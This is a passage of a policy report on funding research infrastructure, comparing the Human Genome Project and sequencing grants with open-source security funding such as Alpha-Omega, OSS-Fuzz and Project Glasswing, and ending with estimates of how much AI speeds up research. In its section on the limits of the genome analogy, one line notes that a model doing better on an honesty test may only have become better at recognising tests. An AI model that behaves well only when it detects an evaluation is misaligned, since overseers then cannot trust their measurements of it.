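Each center still had to know what the others had done. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, their leaders agreed to put new sequence online within 24 hours; US policy had allowed six months. Rapid sharing came from two laboratories, the Sanger Centre in England and one in St. Louis, which were sequencing a tiny worm and shared unfinished data to coordinate their work and catch mistakes. The scientists also hoped it would discourage gene patents. Practice was looser than the rule, and a month before the meeting the Sanger Centre was still posting weekly. Germany,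 France and Japan had conflicting policies, but they had little choice except to adapt, since NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for about 90% of the human sequencing. A consortium with two dominant funders can quickly settle disputes that equal partners might argue about for years.

### Celera

Craig Venter, a biologist who had left NIH, launched Celera in May 1998 and promised to sequence the genome within three years. miniPCR's *The Human Genome Project* puts Celera's private funding at $300 million. Celera's parent company also owned Applied Biosystems, the leading maker of sequencing machines.

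The public centers first divided the genome into large pieces, worked out where each piece belonged on a map, and then broke each piece into fragments to read. Celera skipped the map, broke up the whole genome at once, and relied on software to fit tens of millions of fragments together. This is quicker but riskier, because human DNA is full of repeated passages, so fragments from different places can look alike.

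Celera also combined its own data with the public project's, which the Bermuda rules made available to everyone. Leaders of the public project later argued that Celera's method had not worked independently, but Celera's scientists disputed this. Either way, Celera's speed is poor evidence of what one integrated team can do alone.

Celera's effect on the public project is clearer. Within months of Celera's launch, the project's leaders moved their completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised an earlier draft, putting off their goal of a near-perfect sequence. Many observers credited Celera, but better sequencing machines had also come on the market. Limn's *The Genomic Open* reports that in the fall of 1998 the Sanger Centre bought 30 of the new machines at $300,000 each, and Eric Lander's center in Massachusetts bought 125. The US budget for the project rose only 4% in 1999 and 14% in 2000,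 so extra American money explains little of the change. The new machines would probably have sped up the project even without Celera, though perhaps later and by less.

Celera and the public centers both published drafts of the human genome in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, though its draft still had gaps, while the public centers worked for two more years to fill theirs. As a company, Celera had little reason to finish a sequence that its competitors were about to give away.

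Celera matched the speed of a public network that had started years earlier, but there is no good evidence that it did so at a much lower price. Its effort cost $300 million, and the public draft alone cost an estimated $300 million worldwide. The $2.7 billion figure for the public project covers more than the draft.

### Two years of private ownership

Celera sold access to its data. Drug companies paid $5–15 million a year, while universities and nonprofits paid $7,500–15,000 per laboratory. Academics could look at the sequence and publish research on it for free, but anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a license. Customers knew the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but they paid because they didn't want to wait.

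*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) measures how this short period of ownership affected later research. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were for a time available only from Celera. By 2009 those genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of them were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. If Celera's genes had matched the others, there would have been about 1,400 more publications and 40 more tests.

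Part of that gap came from differences between the genes rather than from ownership. Public laboratories had targeted medically important genes first, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's were less promising on average. Adjusting for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001 reduced the estimated loss to 20–30%.

Williams then tried two comparisons that largely avoid the problem. The first followed each gene over time. Publications about Celera's genes jumped in the first year after the genes became public and stayed at the higher level, which suggests that researchers were not simply holding back finished papers. The second covered only Celera's genes, of which 1,047 became public in 2002 and 635 in 2003. Earlier research on the genes did not predict which ones were released later. The number of new papers soon evened out between the two groups, but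 in 2008 the genes released later were still less likely to have a known link to a disease or other trait. The yearly differences were statistically significant only some of the time. Still, the data are consistent with the idea that each extra year of ownership led to the loss of a year of research, which nobody made up afterward.

The risk of losing money in later fee negotiations could explain why companies didn't just buy licenses from Celera. Suppose a genetic test would cost $2 million to develop and would earn $3 million. If a company develops the test first and Celera then demands half the earnings, the company keeps $1.5 million and loses $500,000 overall. Agreeing on the fee beforehand would solve this, but Celera would have to guess the company's costs, and the talks could fail. Williams cites a finding that only 23% of licenses in chemicals and pharmaceuticals are agreed in advance,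 and Celera seems to have negotiated mostly afterward.

These findings don't show that Celera did more harm than good, and Williams leaves that question open. A rough calculation suggests that a small speed-up of the field would have been enough to make up for the loss. If Celera owned 1,047 genes for one year and 635 for two, the total is about 2,300 gene-years. Bringing all 27,882 genes forward by one month would gain about the same amount. The calculation treats every gene as equally valuable and assumes that each year of ownership cost a full year of research, which is somewhat harsh on Celera.

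Paying Celera to release its data would have been better still. Williams mentions a buyout, in which a government or another body pays the owner a lump sum and puts the property in the public domain. If a start-up has built a good proof tool but is struggling to sell it, a safety funder could buy the tool and publish it, which may be cheaper than founding an FRO to build another.

### Why drug companies paid for open data

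Large drug companies provided some of the money for open genetic data. Sturdy (2025), in *The commercial roots of the genomic commons*, argues that they were protecting themselves from other companies' patents. In the early 1990s, small biotechnology companies began applying for patents on thousands of short sequences that identify genes, often without knowing what the genes did. By early 1994, one had filed on 9,900 sequences, and another claimed to have filed on 40,000 more. Drug companies might have to negotiate with the patent owners before developing a product.

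SmithKline Beecham made a $125 million deal for exclusive access to one collection of gene sequences. Merck instead gave an initial $10 million to Washington University and other laboratories to produce the same kind of data and publish it, which made the published sequences much harder for anyone to own.

The same dispute arose over single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), places where one person's DNA differs from another's by a single base. Researchers use them as landmarks to find genes involved in disease. In July 1997 Abbott Laboratories announced that it would invest up to $45 million in a company building private SNP databases. Two months later, an NIH advisory council backed a public database after a discussion led by a Merck executive. The resulting SNP Consortium started producing data in 1999. It also had about $45 million, of which the Wellcome Trust gave roughly $14 million.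 Most of the companies gave about $3 million each, less than a drug company might pay Celera in a single year.

The consortium planned to find 300,000 SNPs in two years. By February 2001, it and the Human Genome Project had together published a map of 1.4 million. *The evolution of comparative genomics* attributes much of this success to the faster pace of the genome project, so the consortium benefited from luck as well as good management. Its goal was also easy to agree on, because every drug company needed the same genetic landmarks and none could sell them as a medicine. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, spent years arguing over what to build.

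Sturdy's account should make a funder cautious about expecting similar generosity elsewhere. The drug companies paid because somebody was about to charge them for data they needed. Companies face no such threat with the Great Refactor, since the old libraries are already free and nobody will start charging those that ignore the project. AI companies might behave more like Merck if one private firm owned the tests that regulators required them to pass.

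### The $1,000 genome

NHGRI kept paying for new sequencing technology after the genome project ended. Sequencing a mammal-sized genome cost $10 million to $50 million in 2004, according to The Scientist's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant*. The institute set out to reduce that to $1,000 within ten years.

The institute ran the program much as DARPA would have. It set a numerical goal, a hundredfold cut in cost in the first five years and another in the next five, and funded rival methods that ranged from shrinking the existing machines to pulling single DNA molecules through tiny holes. It gave money to both universities and companies, set milestones, and managed the projects actively. Of the 67 lead researchers, 35 had never had NIH funding before, which Schloss counts as a success because the institute wanted physicists and engineers. Some of them could easily have built a device that nobody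 needed, so in its technology grants generally, the institute's staff encouraged such applicants to find a biologist who would say what experiments the device would make possible. Funders of safety tools could ask for the same from a maintainer or an evaluation team.

The program cost somewhat more than $200 million. It made its last awards, worth $14.5 million, in August 2014, according to NHGRI's *$1,000 Genome Program*. The institute's own sequencing centers reached about $1,000 per genome a few years later. The cost per genome in the institute's records, republished in DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, fell from $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022.

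It is hard to say how much of this the grants achieved. The steepest fall came in 2008, when the cost dropped from about $3 million in January to $750,000 in October as centers switched to a new generation of machines. The most successful of the new methods came from Solexa, a company founded by two Cambridge chemists. Cambridge Enterprise, the university's commercial arm, says that it and a venture capital firm, which put in £600,000, gave Solexa its first money in 1998. That was six years before the $1,000 genome program began, so the 2008 drop would probably have happened without the program.

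The grants deserve more credit for nanopore sequencing, which reads DNA using tiny holes. David Deamer and Daniel Branton had the idea in 1989, and NHGRI first funded them in 1995. According to Schloss, Oxford Nanopore released the first commercial machine in 2015. The company never had a grant from the institute, but it licensed inventions from many researchers who did. The 20 years between the first grant and the commercial machine are far longer than an FRO or a single DARPA program lasts, and it took a permanent institute to keep renewing the funding.

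Schloss, who ran the program and so is not a neutral source, writes that it helped fund versions of nearly all the sequencing technologies now on sale. In *The future of sequencing* (2014), Greenleaf and Sidow, both university geneticists, say that the institute's investments "seeded" much of the progress, which seems about right. Marblestone and colleagues attribute cheap sequencing to a "fortuitous mixture" of the genome project, academic discovery and industry. Even if the grants deserve only a little of the credit, they were worth their cost, since $200 million would have bought only four to 20 genomes at 2004 prices.

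The public centers also helped by being reliable customers. Applied Biosystems sold $1 billion of machines in 1999, so a company thinking of developing a better one could see that there were buyers.

### The Protein Structure Initiative

In 2000 another part of NIH, the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, tried to repeat the genome project's success with proteins. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, but working out one shape could take a laboratory years. The institute's Protein Structure Initiative paid large centers to automate the work. The centers mostly chose proteins unlike any whose shape was already known, so that each new structure would help scientists predict the shapes of related proteins.

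The first phase cost about $270 million over five years and produced around 1,100 structures, or roughly $245,000 each, including the cost of developing the methods. The centers later became much more productive, but many biologists had no use for the proteins the centers chose. By 2007 the structural biologist Gregory Petsko was calling for the program to end and for its money to return to ordinary research grants. The institute redesigned the third phase so that the centers would work with biologists on proteins they cared about. In 2013 it decided not to renew the program, which closed in 2015.

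Like sequencing, the initiative had a measurable output and a falling unit cost, but these were not enough. García-Sancho and fellow historians point out that producing sequence and using it became fully separate jobs only in the Human Genome Project, especially toward its end. The separation did little harm there because the centers were sequencing the whole genome and would eventually reach every gene a user wanted. The protein centers could solve only a small fraction of all proteins, so it mattered a great deal who chose them.

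The verdict may have been too harsh. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted protein shapes accurately after training on the public archive of known structures, which included thousands of unusual examples from the initiative. Nobody knows how much worse AlphaFold would have been without them, and the institute could not have counted on its success in 2013.

The Great Refactor could make the same mistake with lines of code. A team with a target of 100 million lines has a reason to choose libraries that are easy to translate, and might reach it with code that few people run. The Exascale Computing Project's rule, which gave a team credit only when others used its product, would guard against this.

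### Where the analogy stops

Sequencing was an unusually easy kind of project to pay for. The software that read the machines' output gave every base a quality score,

Q = −10 log₁₀ p,

where p is the estimated chance that the base is wrong. A score of 40 means one chance in 10,000. A funder could order a stretch of DNA at a stated quality, compare the price at two centers, and check the result by sequencing part of it again. When the project's leaders met in Bermuda in 1998, they could look at each major center's "optimism factor", the ratio of what it had promised to what it had delivered. (Even here, the finish line was partly a matter of definition. The sequence completed in 2003 left out about 8% of the genome, which other scientists read only in 2022.)

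Some safety engineering comes close to this. A kernel proof is either complete or not, and a funder can count translated libraries and the products that use them. Much of alignment research has no such measure. Nobody can say what it costs to make a model one unit less deceptive, and a model that does better on a test of honesty may have become more honest or better at recognizing tests. Without a trustworthy measure, a funder can still support many methods, as the genome project did in its early years, but has no sound basis for then choosing the best five centers and dropping the rest, as the project did next. A race with a private company wouldn't help much either, since the company could declare victory by its own definition.

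The case for openness also has limits in security. A translated library or a proof tool should be released publicly as soon as it is usable, and Williams's results suggest that even a year or two of restrictive licensing can do lasting damage. But a Bermuda rule for newly found vulnerabilities would give attackers a fresh list every day, and publishing the questions in an AI evaluation would let developers train on them.

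Finally, a base that the project read correctly in 2003 is still correct. The databases need upkeep, but a new operating system does not invalidate the sequence, and no attacker is looking for a way to break it. By contrast, a software library that nobody has updated since 2003 is almost certainly unsafe now, even if it was safe then.

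## Open-source security: who maintains what has been built

Almost every company depends on old open-source libraries that a few strangers maintain. Somebody has to find the flaws in this code, fix them, and do the upkeep, which means reviewing changes, publishing new versions and answering users for as long as anyone runs the software. Since 2014, companies, governments and nonprofits have tried many ways of paying for this work, and have found it much easier to pay for finding flaws than for upkeep.

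### Heartbleed and the first rescue

In 2014 about two-thirds of active websites ran on server programs that normally used OpenSSL for encryption. OpenSSL had a feature called a heartbeat, in which one computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other returns the message to show that the connection still works. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. An attacker could send one byte, claim that it was 64 kilobytes, and get back nearly 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, sometimes including its secret keys.

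A doctoral student wrote the feature, and the OpenSSL developer who reviewed it missed the mistake, which stayed in released versions for two years. Days after the news broke, Steve Marquess, who managed the project's money, wrote that OpenSSL received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. He thought it needed at least six. OpenSSL also earned under $1 million a year from contracts, but customers paying for new features have little reason to pay for reviews of existing code.

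Within three weeks of Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation had persuaded 13 technology companies to back a consortium called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Each company promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, which came to at least $3.9 million in total. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and an audit, and supported other neglected software such as the programs that set computers' clocks. The $3.9 million was less than 1% of the cost of the Heartbleed cleanup. The companies could have afforded it at any time in the previous decade, but they didn't agree to contribute until after Heartbleed.

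A shortage of maintainers can also give attackers a way in. In 2024 an engineer at Microsoft discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression library found in most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years helping its tired, lone maintainer and earned the right to publish releases. An audit in 2022 would have found nothing wrong with the code, but a second, paid maintainer might have made Jia Tan's help unnecessary.

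### The $150 million plan

In 2020 the Linux Foundation folded the initiative into a larger consortium, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The next emergency came in December 2021 from Log4j, a volunteer-maintained logging library for Java. A flaw let attackers take over a server by getting it to log a particular line of text. After meetings at the White House, the OpenSSF presented a ten-part plan in May 2022 that would cost about $150 million over two years. It included training for programmers, audits of up to 200 important components a year, and the replacement of memory-unsafe code.

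Six companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, pledged $30 million at the launch. The OpenSSF does not appear to have announced raising the other $120 million. SEMATECH's members had to pay fixed dues, but any company could endorse this plan and leave the funding to others.

Alpha-Omega, a smaller fund inside the OpenSSF, has done better. Google and Microsoft started it in February 2022 with $5 million, and the next year it made ten grants to eight organizations, according to its *Reports*. Amazon later joined them, and the three companies direct the fund together, which Alpha-Omega (2024) says keeps its decisions efficient. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the grants pay for full-time security engineers, audits and better release tools, among other things.

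Much of the money goes to the registries from which programmers download packages, where one improvement can protect thousands of projects. For example, Alpha-Omega's *AO Quarterly Report 2025 Q3* (2025) describes how the Rust Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the Rust language, introduced "trusted publishing" on Rust's registry. A developer's build system now gets a short-lived credential for each release, so thieves have no permanent password to steal. This is sensible work, but Alpha-Omega mostly reports what its grantees finished, and nobody seems to have measured how many attacks the work prevented.

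In March 2026, seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million for Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF to manage (Linux Foundation, 2026). That is a large sum for this field, but a twelfth of what the 2022 plan called for.

### OSS-Fuzz

Google has run OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service, since 2016, partly in response to Heartbleed. Fuzzing means feeding a program enormous numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. A project's maintainers write small test programs that pass the inputs to their code, and Google supplies the computers. By May 2025 the service had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects. Google does not seem to publish what the service costs to run.

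The maintainers still write the patches, but OSS-Fuzz makes their job easier. Each report comes with an input that reproduces the crash, and the service tests the patched code to check that the crash is gone. Projects have to sign up, so reports mostly go to people who want them.

Fuzzing misses flaws in any code that the test programs don't reach. In 2024 Google used AI to write more test programs and found a flaw in OpenSSL that had probably been there for 20 years. The service also depends on Google alone. The company has good reason to continue it because it uses a lot of open-source software, but nobody could make it do so.

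### Let's Encrypt and Prossimo

The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) is a nonprofit with no planned end date. Its main service, Let's Encrypt, opened to the public in 2015. It issues the digital certificates that websites need to prove their identity and encrypt their traffic. Most websites used to pay for certificates and install them by hand, but Let's Encrypt made them free and automatic. It planned to spend $3.6 million in 2019, when it was serving more than 150 million websites, or about 2.4 cents per website.

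Almost all of Let's Encrypt's work is upkeep, and sponsors have paid for it year after year. One reason may be that failure would be obvious. Its certificates have usually lasted 90 days, so if the service closed, browsers would be warning people away from millions of websites within three months. Neglect of a software library is harder to notice, because the library keeps working normally until somebody attacks it.

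ISRG's Prossimo project resembles the Great Refactor on a smaller scale. It raises money and pays outside developers to rewrite important C programs in Rust. One of these programs is sudo, the command that lets a user act as a computer's administrator. Work on the Rust version began in late 2022. The Trifecta Tech Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit, later took it over, and Ubuntu made it the default in October 2025. So one distributor's decision can solve much of the adoption problem.

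The next month the developers had to fix two flaws in the program, one of which could expose part of a password that a user had started typing. Neither was a memory error, the kind of flaw Rust is designed to prevent, so the program still needed maintainers available to fix other kinds.

### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

Since 2022 the German government has funded open-source software as a kind of public infrastructure, through what is now the Sovereign Tech Agency. By late 2024 the agency had put more than €23 million into about 60 projects, an average of nearly €400,000 each. It contracts for specific work, including work that rarely attracts donors, such as tests, documentation and tidying up old code. It has also started paying some maintainers directly.

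It is a funder, so it has few of the hiring problems of a state institute like AISI. The maintainers stay where they are and keep control of their projects. But its money comes from a national budget, and German taxpayers receive only a small part of the benefit. A minister looking for savings could reasonably ask why other countries don't pay.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA used a prize competition, the AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. Forty-two teams entered the semifinal in 2024, and seven reached the final in August 2025. The organizers planted 63 flaws in real C and Java projects and gave the systems 54 million lines of code to search. Teams earned more for fast and accurate patches.

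The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70, so some accounts report lower success rates. An average patch took 45 minutes. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. All 11 patches were for Java code, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, even though memory errors are mainly a problem in C.

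DARPA's most quoted figure is $152 per task. It counts each team's successes separately, and a success could be a demonstrated flaw, a patch, or a correct judgment about someone else's bug report. According to the same presentation, teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and AI models in the final, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. A single good system would have cost less, because the seven teams duplicated one another's work. None of these figures includes the prizes, which totaled $29.5 million (DARPA 2024).

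The finalists had to release their systems as open-source software, and DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for using them on real code. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux and Android, and had earned $830,000, or $10,000 per flaw.

The tools are therefore in use, but mostly by the people who built them. Theori, which came third, sells its system to companies but had signed up fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't see how the system would work on their machines, and others couldn't get permission to try it. The runner-up, Trail of Bits, has had more success with medical devices, in a partnership with the US health department. As with HACMS, DARPA got a convincing demonstration by its deadline and then had to look for users.

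### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking to release. Instead, it gave access to organizations that run or maintain important software through Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations got access. In June Anthropic invited about 150 more, from over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. OpenAI has similar programs called Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak.

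Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* promises up to $100 million in credits for using the model, about the price of the Great Refactor, and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Notebookcheck reports that $2.5 million of the donations went to Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j and many other projects. In August Anthropic added $35 million in credits for open-source security. Credits can't pay salaries, however, and TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out that they help only projects that already have people to run the model.

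Companies have used the model well on their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners together found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Business customers also used an ordinary Anthropic model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they were fast largely because they were fixing their own code, whereas an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer.

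Anthropic has also searched open-source projects itself, with much slower results. Anthropic (2026) gives the position on November 2:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Of those, confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
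| Patched, out of all 5,087 reported | 629 |

The reports went to 680 projects. One patched flaw was a critical memory error in OpenSSL, 12 years after Heartbleed. Another was in Dnsmasq, the home-router program that had one primary maintainer in 2017.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), the 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of what got fixed. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in belittling a rival source.

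Its other criticisms are stronger. More than 1,600 of Anthropic's findings were duplicates. The 94% accuracy rate covers only the candidates that outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and it counts duplicates as correct. In June the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. The company has published more since, but outsiders still can't check most of the candidates.

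VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. Bradley and Sastry assumed a similar rate, 0.5%, when they estimated the Great Refactor's benefits. This is a useful check on their assumption, but a weak one, because attackers have had only a few months to exploit the flaws and many had already been patched.

### More reports than patches

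By May 22 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, and 97 had patches, according to figures that Openwall (2026) preserved. Over the next 164 days it reported 3,491 more, and the number of patches rose by 532. Maintainers were getting about 21 reports a day from this one company and fixing about three. Reported flaws with no known patch roughly tripled, to 4,458. Some of these are false alarms or duplicates, and maintainers may have quietly fixed others, but the backlog is clearly growing.

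Other people are sending reports too. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70 (Poireault, 2026, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". People using the same AI tools kept reporting the same bugs.

Curl, a program for transferring data, runs on billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped paying rewards for bug reports in January 2026 because so many were worthless. The reports have since improved, but checking them still takes time. Mythos reported five "confirmed" flaws in curl, and after hours of work only one remained, of low severity. Of 34 later reports from Anthropic that curl published, its developers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess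 nine, according to VulnCheck.

Some maintainers have temporarily stopped work. The group that handles vulnerability records for many JavaScript projects closed from September 17 to October 6. Gascón (2026) writes in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work in that field, and that no emergency came up during the break. The group still published more records that September than in any earlier month.

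By May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. In October the company launched a scanner that sends findings without human review to projects that sign up, which moves the checking from Anthropic's contractors to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* openly describes the service as built for projects that can already keep up with serious reports, but this leaves out projects like OpenSSL in 2014.

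An older method combines finding flaws with making sure they are fixed. OSTIF, a nonprofit that arranges security audits of open-source projects, published 24 audits in 2025 with 231 findings. OSTIF (2026) reports that all 50 findings of medium severity or worse were fixed, along with 80% of the minor ones. OSTIF put $2.8 million into open-source security that year, so each finding cost at most about $12,000, even if all the money went to audits. That is far more than it costs to run a model overnight. But a funder who cares about the number of flaws fixed might prefer audits, and could use AI to make them cheaper while keeping the commitment to see each repair through.

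Poireault counts at least five industry efforts to speed up patching that began within about two months in 2026, and the US government has announced a vulnerability clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Some of the industry efforts will mainly help their sponsors' customers. IBM and Red Hat's project, for example, is meant to protect the package versions that Red Hat's business customers use.

### What a maintainer costs

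The Rust Foundation's new fund for maintainers raised $350,000 from Google, Amazon, OpenAI and the Rust project's own leadership council. According to the foundation's *Congratulations to the First Round of Rust Project Maintainers in Residence*, this pays for one full-time maintainer, three half-time maintainers and two smaller grants for a year. The recipients will work on projects such as the program that installs Rust and a tool that warns programmers about likely mistakes.

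The foundation puts the cost of a full-time post at $120,000 a year, about a quarter of what the Great Refactor would spend per person. One reason it can hire at that price may be freedom, as in Aghion and colleagues' model, since the maintainers choose their own work for part of their time. Another is that most of them were already doing the job.

If each of the 4,458 unpatched flaws in Anthropic's count took a maintainer two working days to fix, fixing them all would take about 40 person-years and cost about $4.9 million at the Rust Foundation's rate. That is a twentieth of the credits that Anthropic promised. The obstacle is the shortage of people who know the code, not the total cost. The work is spread over hundreds of projects, and in many of them only one or two people know the code well enough to judge a patch. A funder can't hire more such people in a month, but it could have spent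 the past three years paying someone to learn the code.

The programs in this field differ a great deal in which jobs they cover:

| Program | Who pays | Finding flaws | Fixing them | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega | Technology companies, jointly | Some audits | Yes, through security engineers | While a grant lasts |
| OSS-Fuzz | Google | Yes | Maintainers do it, with good reports | Only of the service itself |
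| ISRG | Sponsors and donors | No | Replaces unsafe programs | Runs Let's Encrypt indefinitely |
| Sovereign Tech Agency | German government | Some | Yes | Partly, through contracts and fellowships |
| AI Cyber Challenge | US government | Yes | Proposes patches | No |
| Project Glasswing | Anthropic | Yes | Partners fix their own code | A small part of the donations |
| Rust maintainers' fund | Companies and the Rust project | No | Some | Yes, for a year at a time |

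Finding flaws suits a prize or an AI company because it quickly produces results that can be counted. DARPA could announce 54 flaws on a stage, and Anthropic can show what its model can do. Good maintenance prevents problems, which leaves less to announce. The funders that do pay for upkeep mostly rely on the software themselves, like Amazon and Google, or treat it as public infrastructure, like Germany.

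Funding for open-source maintenance rarely lasts long. Bradley and Sastry's plan for the Great Refactor sets aside $10 million over five years for maintainers. At $120,000 each, that would employ about 17 people until the money ran out after the fifth year. Employing them permanently would take an endowment of about $50 million at a 4% payout, which would raise the project's cost by half. If its funders can't find that much, they should translate fewer libraries, starting with those whose largest users have agreed to pay the maintainers.

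## How long each form takes to start, and what AI progress changes

AI has begun to shorten the time it takes to build a product, but it does much less to speed up fundraising, contracts and hiring, so start-up now takes a larger share of the total time on many projects.

### From proposal to first output

| Form and example | Proposed | Team at work | First usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused research organization: Theia Labs, through NSF's X-Labs | December 2025, when NSF asked for comments on the program | Chosen in December 2026 for nine months of planning | None yet; full funding starts in 2027 at the earliest |
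| DARPA-style program: ARIA's Safeguarded AI | Early 2024 | Mid-2024 | Toolkit due by the end of 2027 |
| State institute: AISI | April 2023, as a taskforce | By November 2023 | Inspect, May 2024 |
| Consortium: AI Forge | July 2025 | No winners announced yet | None yet |
| AI company team: OpenAI's training monitors | July 2026 | Already employed | August 2026 |

Five cases are too few to rank the forms by how quickly they start, and the cases had different starting points. OpenAI's engineers were already on the payroll. ARIA had a budget before it had a thesis, and Ammann dates the program's start to within months of the thesis. NSF and the organizers of AI Forge had to design a competition first. NSF (2025) expected to make large awards before its fiscal year ended in September 2026, but it named its first teams in December.

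Government procedure took up most of that year, and a privately funded nonprofit can avoid it. Resolution secured its grant in only six weeks, and its founders brought colleagues with them. Private funding can also fail to arrive, as it apparently has for the Great Refactor.

Existing employers have an advantage because they can reassign staff. At OpenAI, contributions to safety and alignment, counted in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, transfers and the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in, though it calls the count only a proxy for effort. A national laboratory could also reassign staff if its sponsor agreed to pay, but a new FRO has no existing staff to move.

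### A simple model

A rough formula for the length of a project is

total time = start-up time + work ÷ (staff × AI speed-up) + adoption time.

Leaving adoption aside, a hypothetical project that needs 200 person-years of work and has 40 staff would take five years to build with no speed-up. An institution that needs three months to start would finish in 5.25 years, and one that needs 18 months would finish in 6.5, which is 24% longer. If AI makes the staff five times as fast, building takes one year and the totals are 1.25 and 2.5 years. The slower start adds 15 months in both cases, but with the speed-up it doubles the total.

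The choice of institution matters less once adoption time is included. The Rust version of sudo took about three years from first work to becoming Ubuntu's default. If users need two years to switch after the building is done, a project with a fivefold speed-up takes 3.25 years in total with a fast start and 4.5 years with a slow one, or 38% longer.

The formula also assumes that all 40 people start on the same day. Real teams hire gradually, and Resolution aims to reach 40–80 staff within two years.

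### How large the speed-up is

OpenAI has published estimates of how often AI agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

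These shares imply a speed-up well short of fivefold. Suppose agents finish a share q of the tasks at no cost in human time, and people do the rest at their old pace. Then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − q).

A 46% success rate implies a speed-up of about 1.9, and a fivefold speed-up would require 80%. The rate varies greatly by task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, which implies a speed-up of 4.8, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models, which implies 1.3. Translating a well-tested library is probably easier for an agent than writing that code, because the agent can keep comparing its version with the original.

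The conversion is crude because it ignores both the time an agent can save even when it needs help and the time people spend checking its work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents do the work of 100 without, a speed-up of about 1.7. Researchers may overstate what they would give up when the question is hypothetical, but the result is close to the 1.9 from the task figures.

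Anthropic may be further along. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company and estimated that its models were improving at roughly twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

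Doubling the pace of progress may require speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI assistance does not supply more of it. If labor and computing power matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labor, so finding better algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Easy ideas also run out sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. That figure is very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff have informally reported about twelvefold.

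The right number for the formula therefore depends on the project. Engineers who rewrite libraries need few large experiments, so they might get most of the gain in labor. A team developing a new way to train models has to wait for its training runs, so it would gain less.

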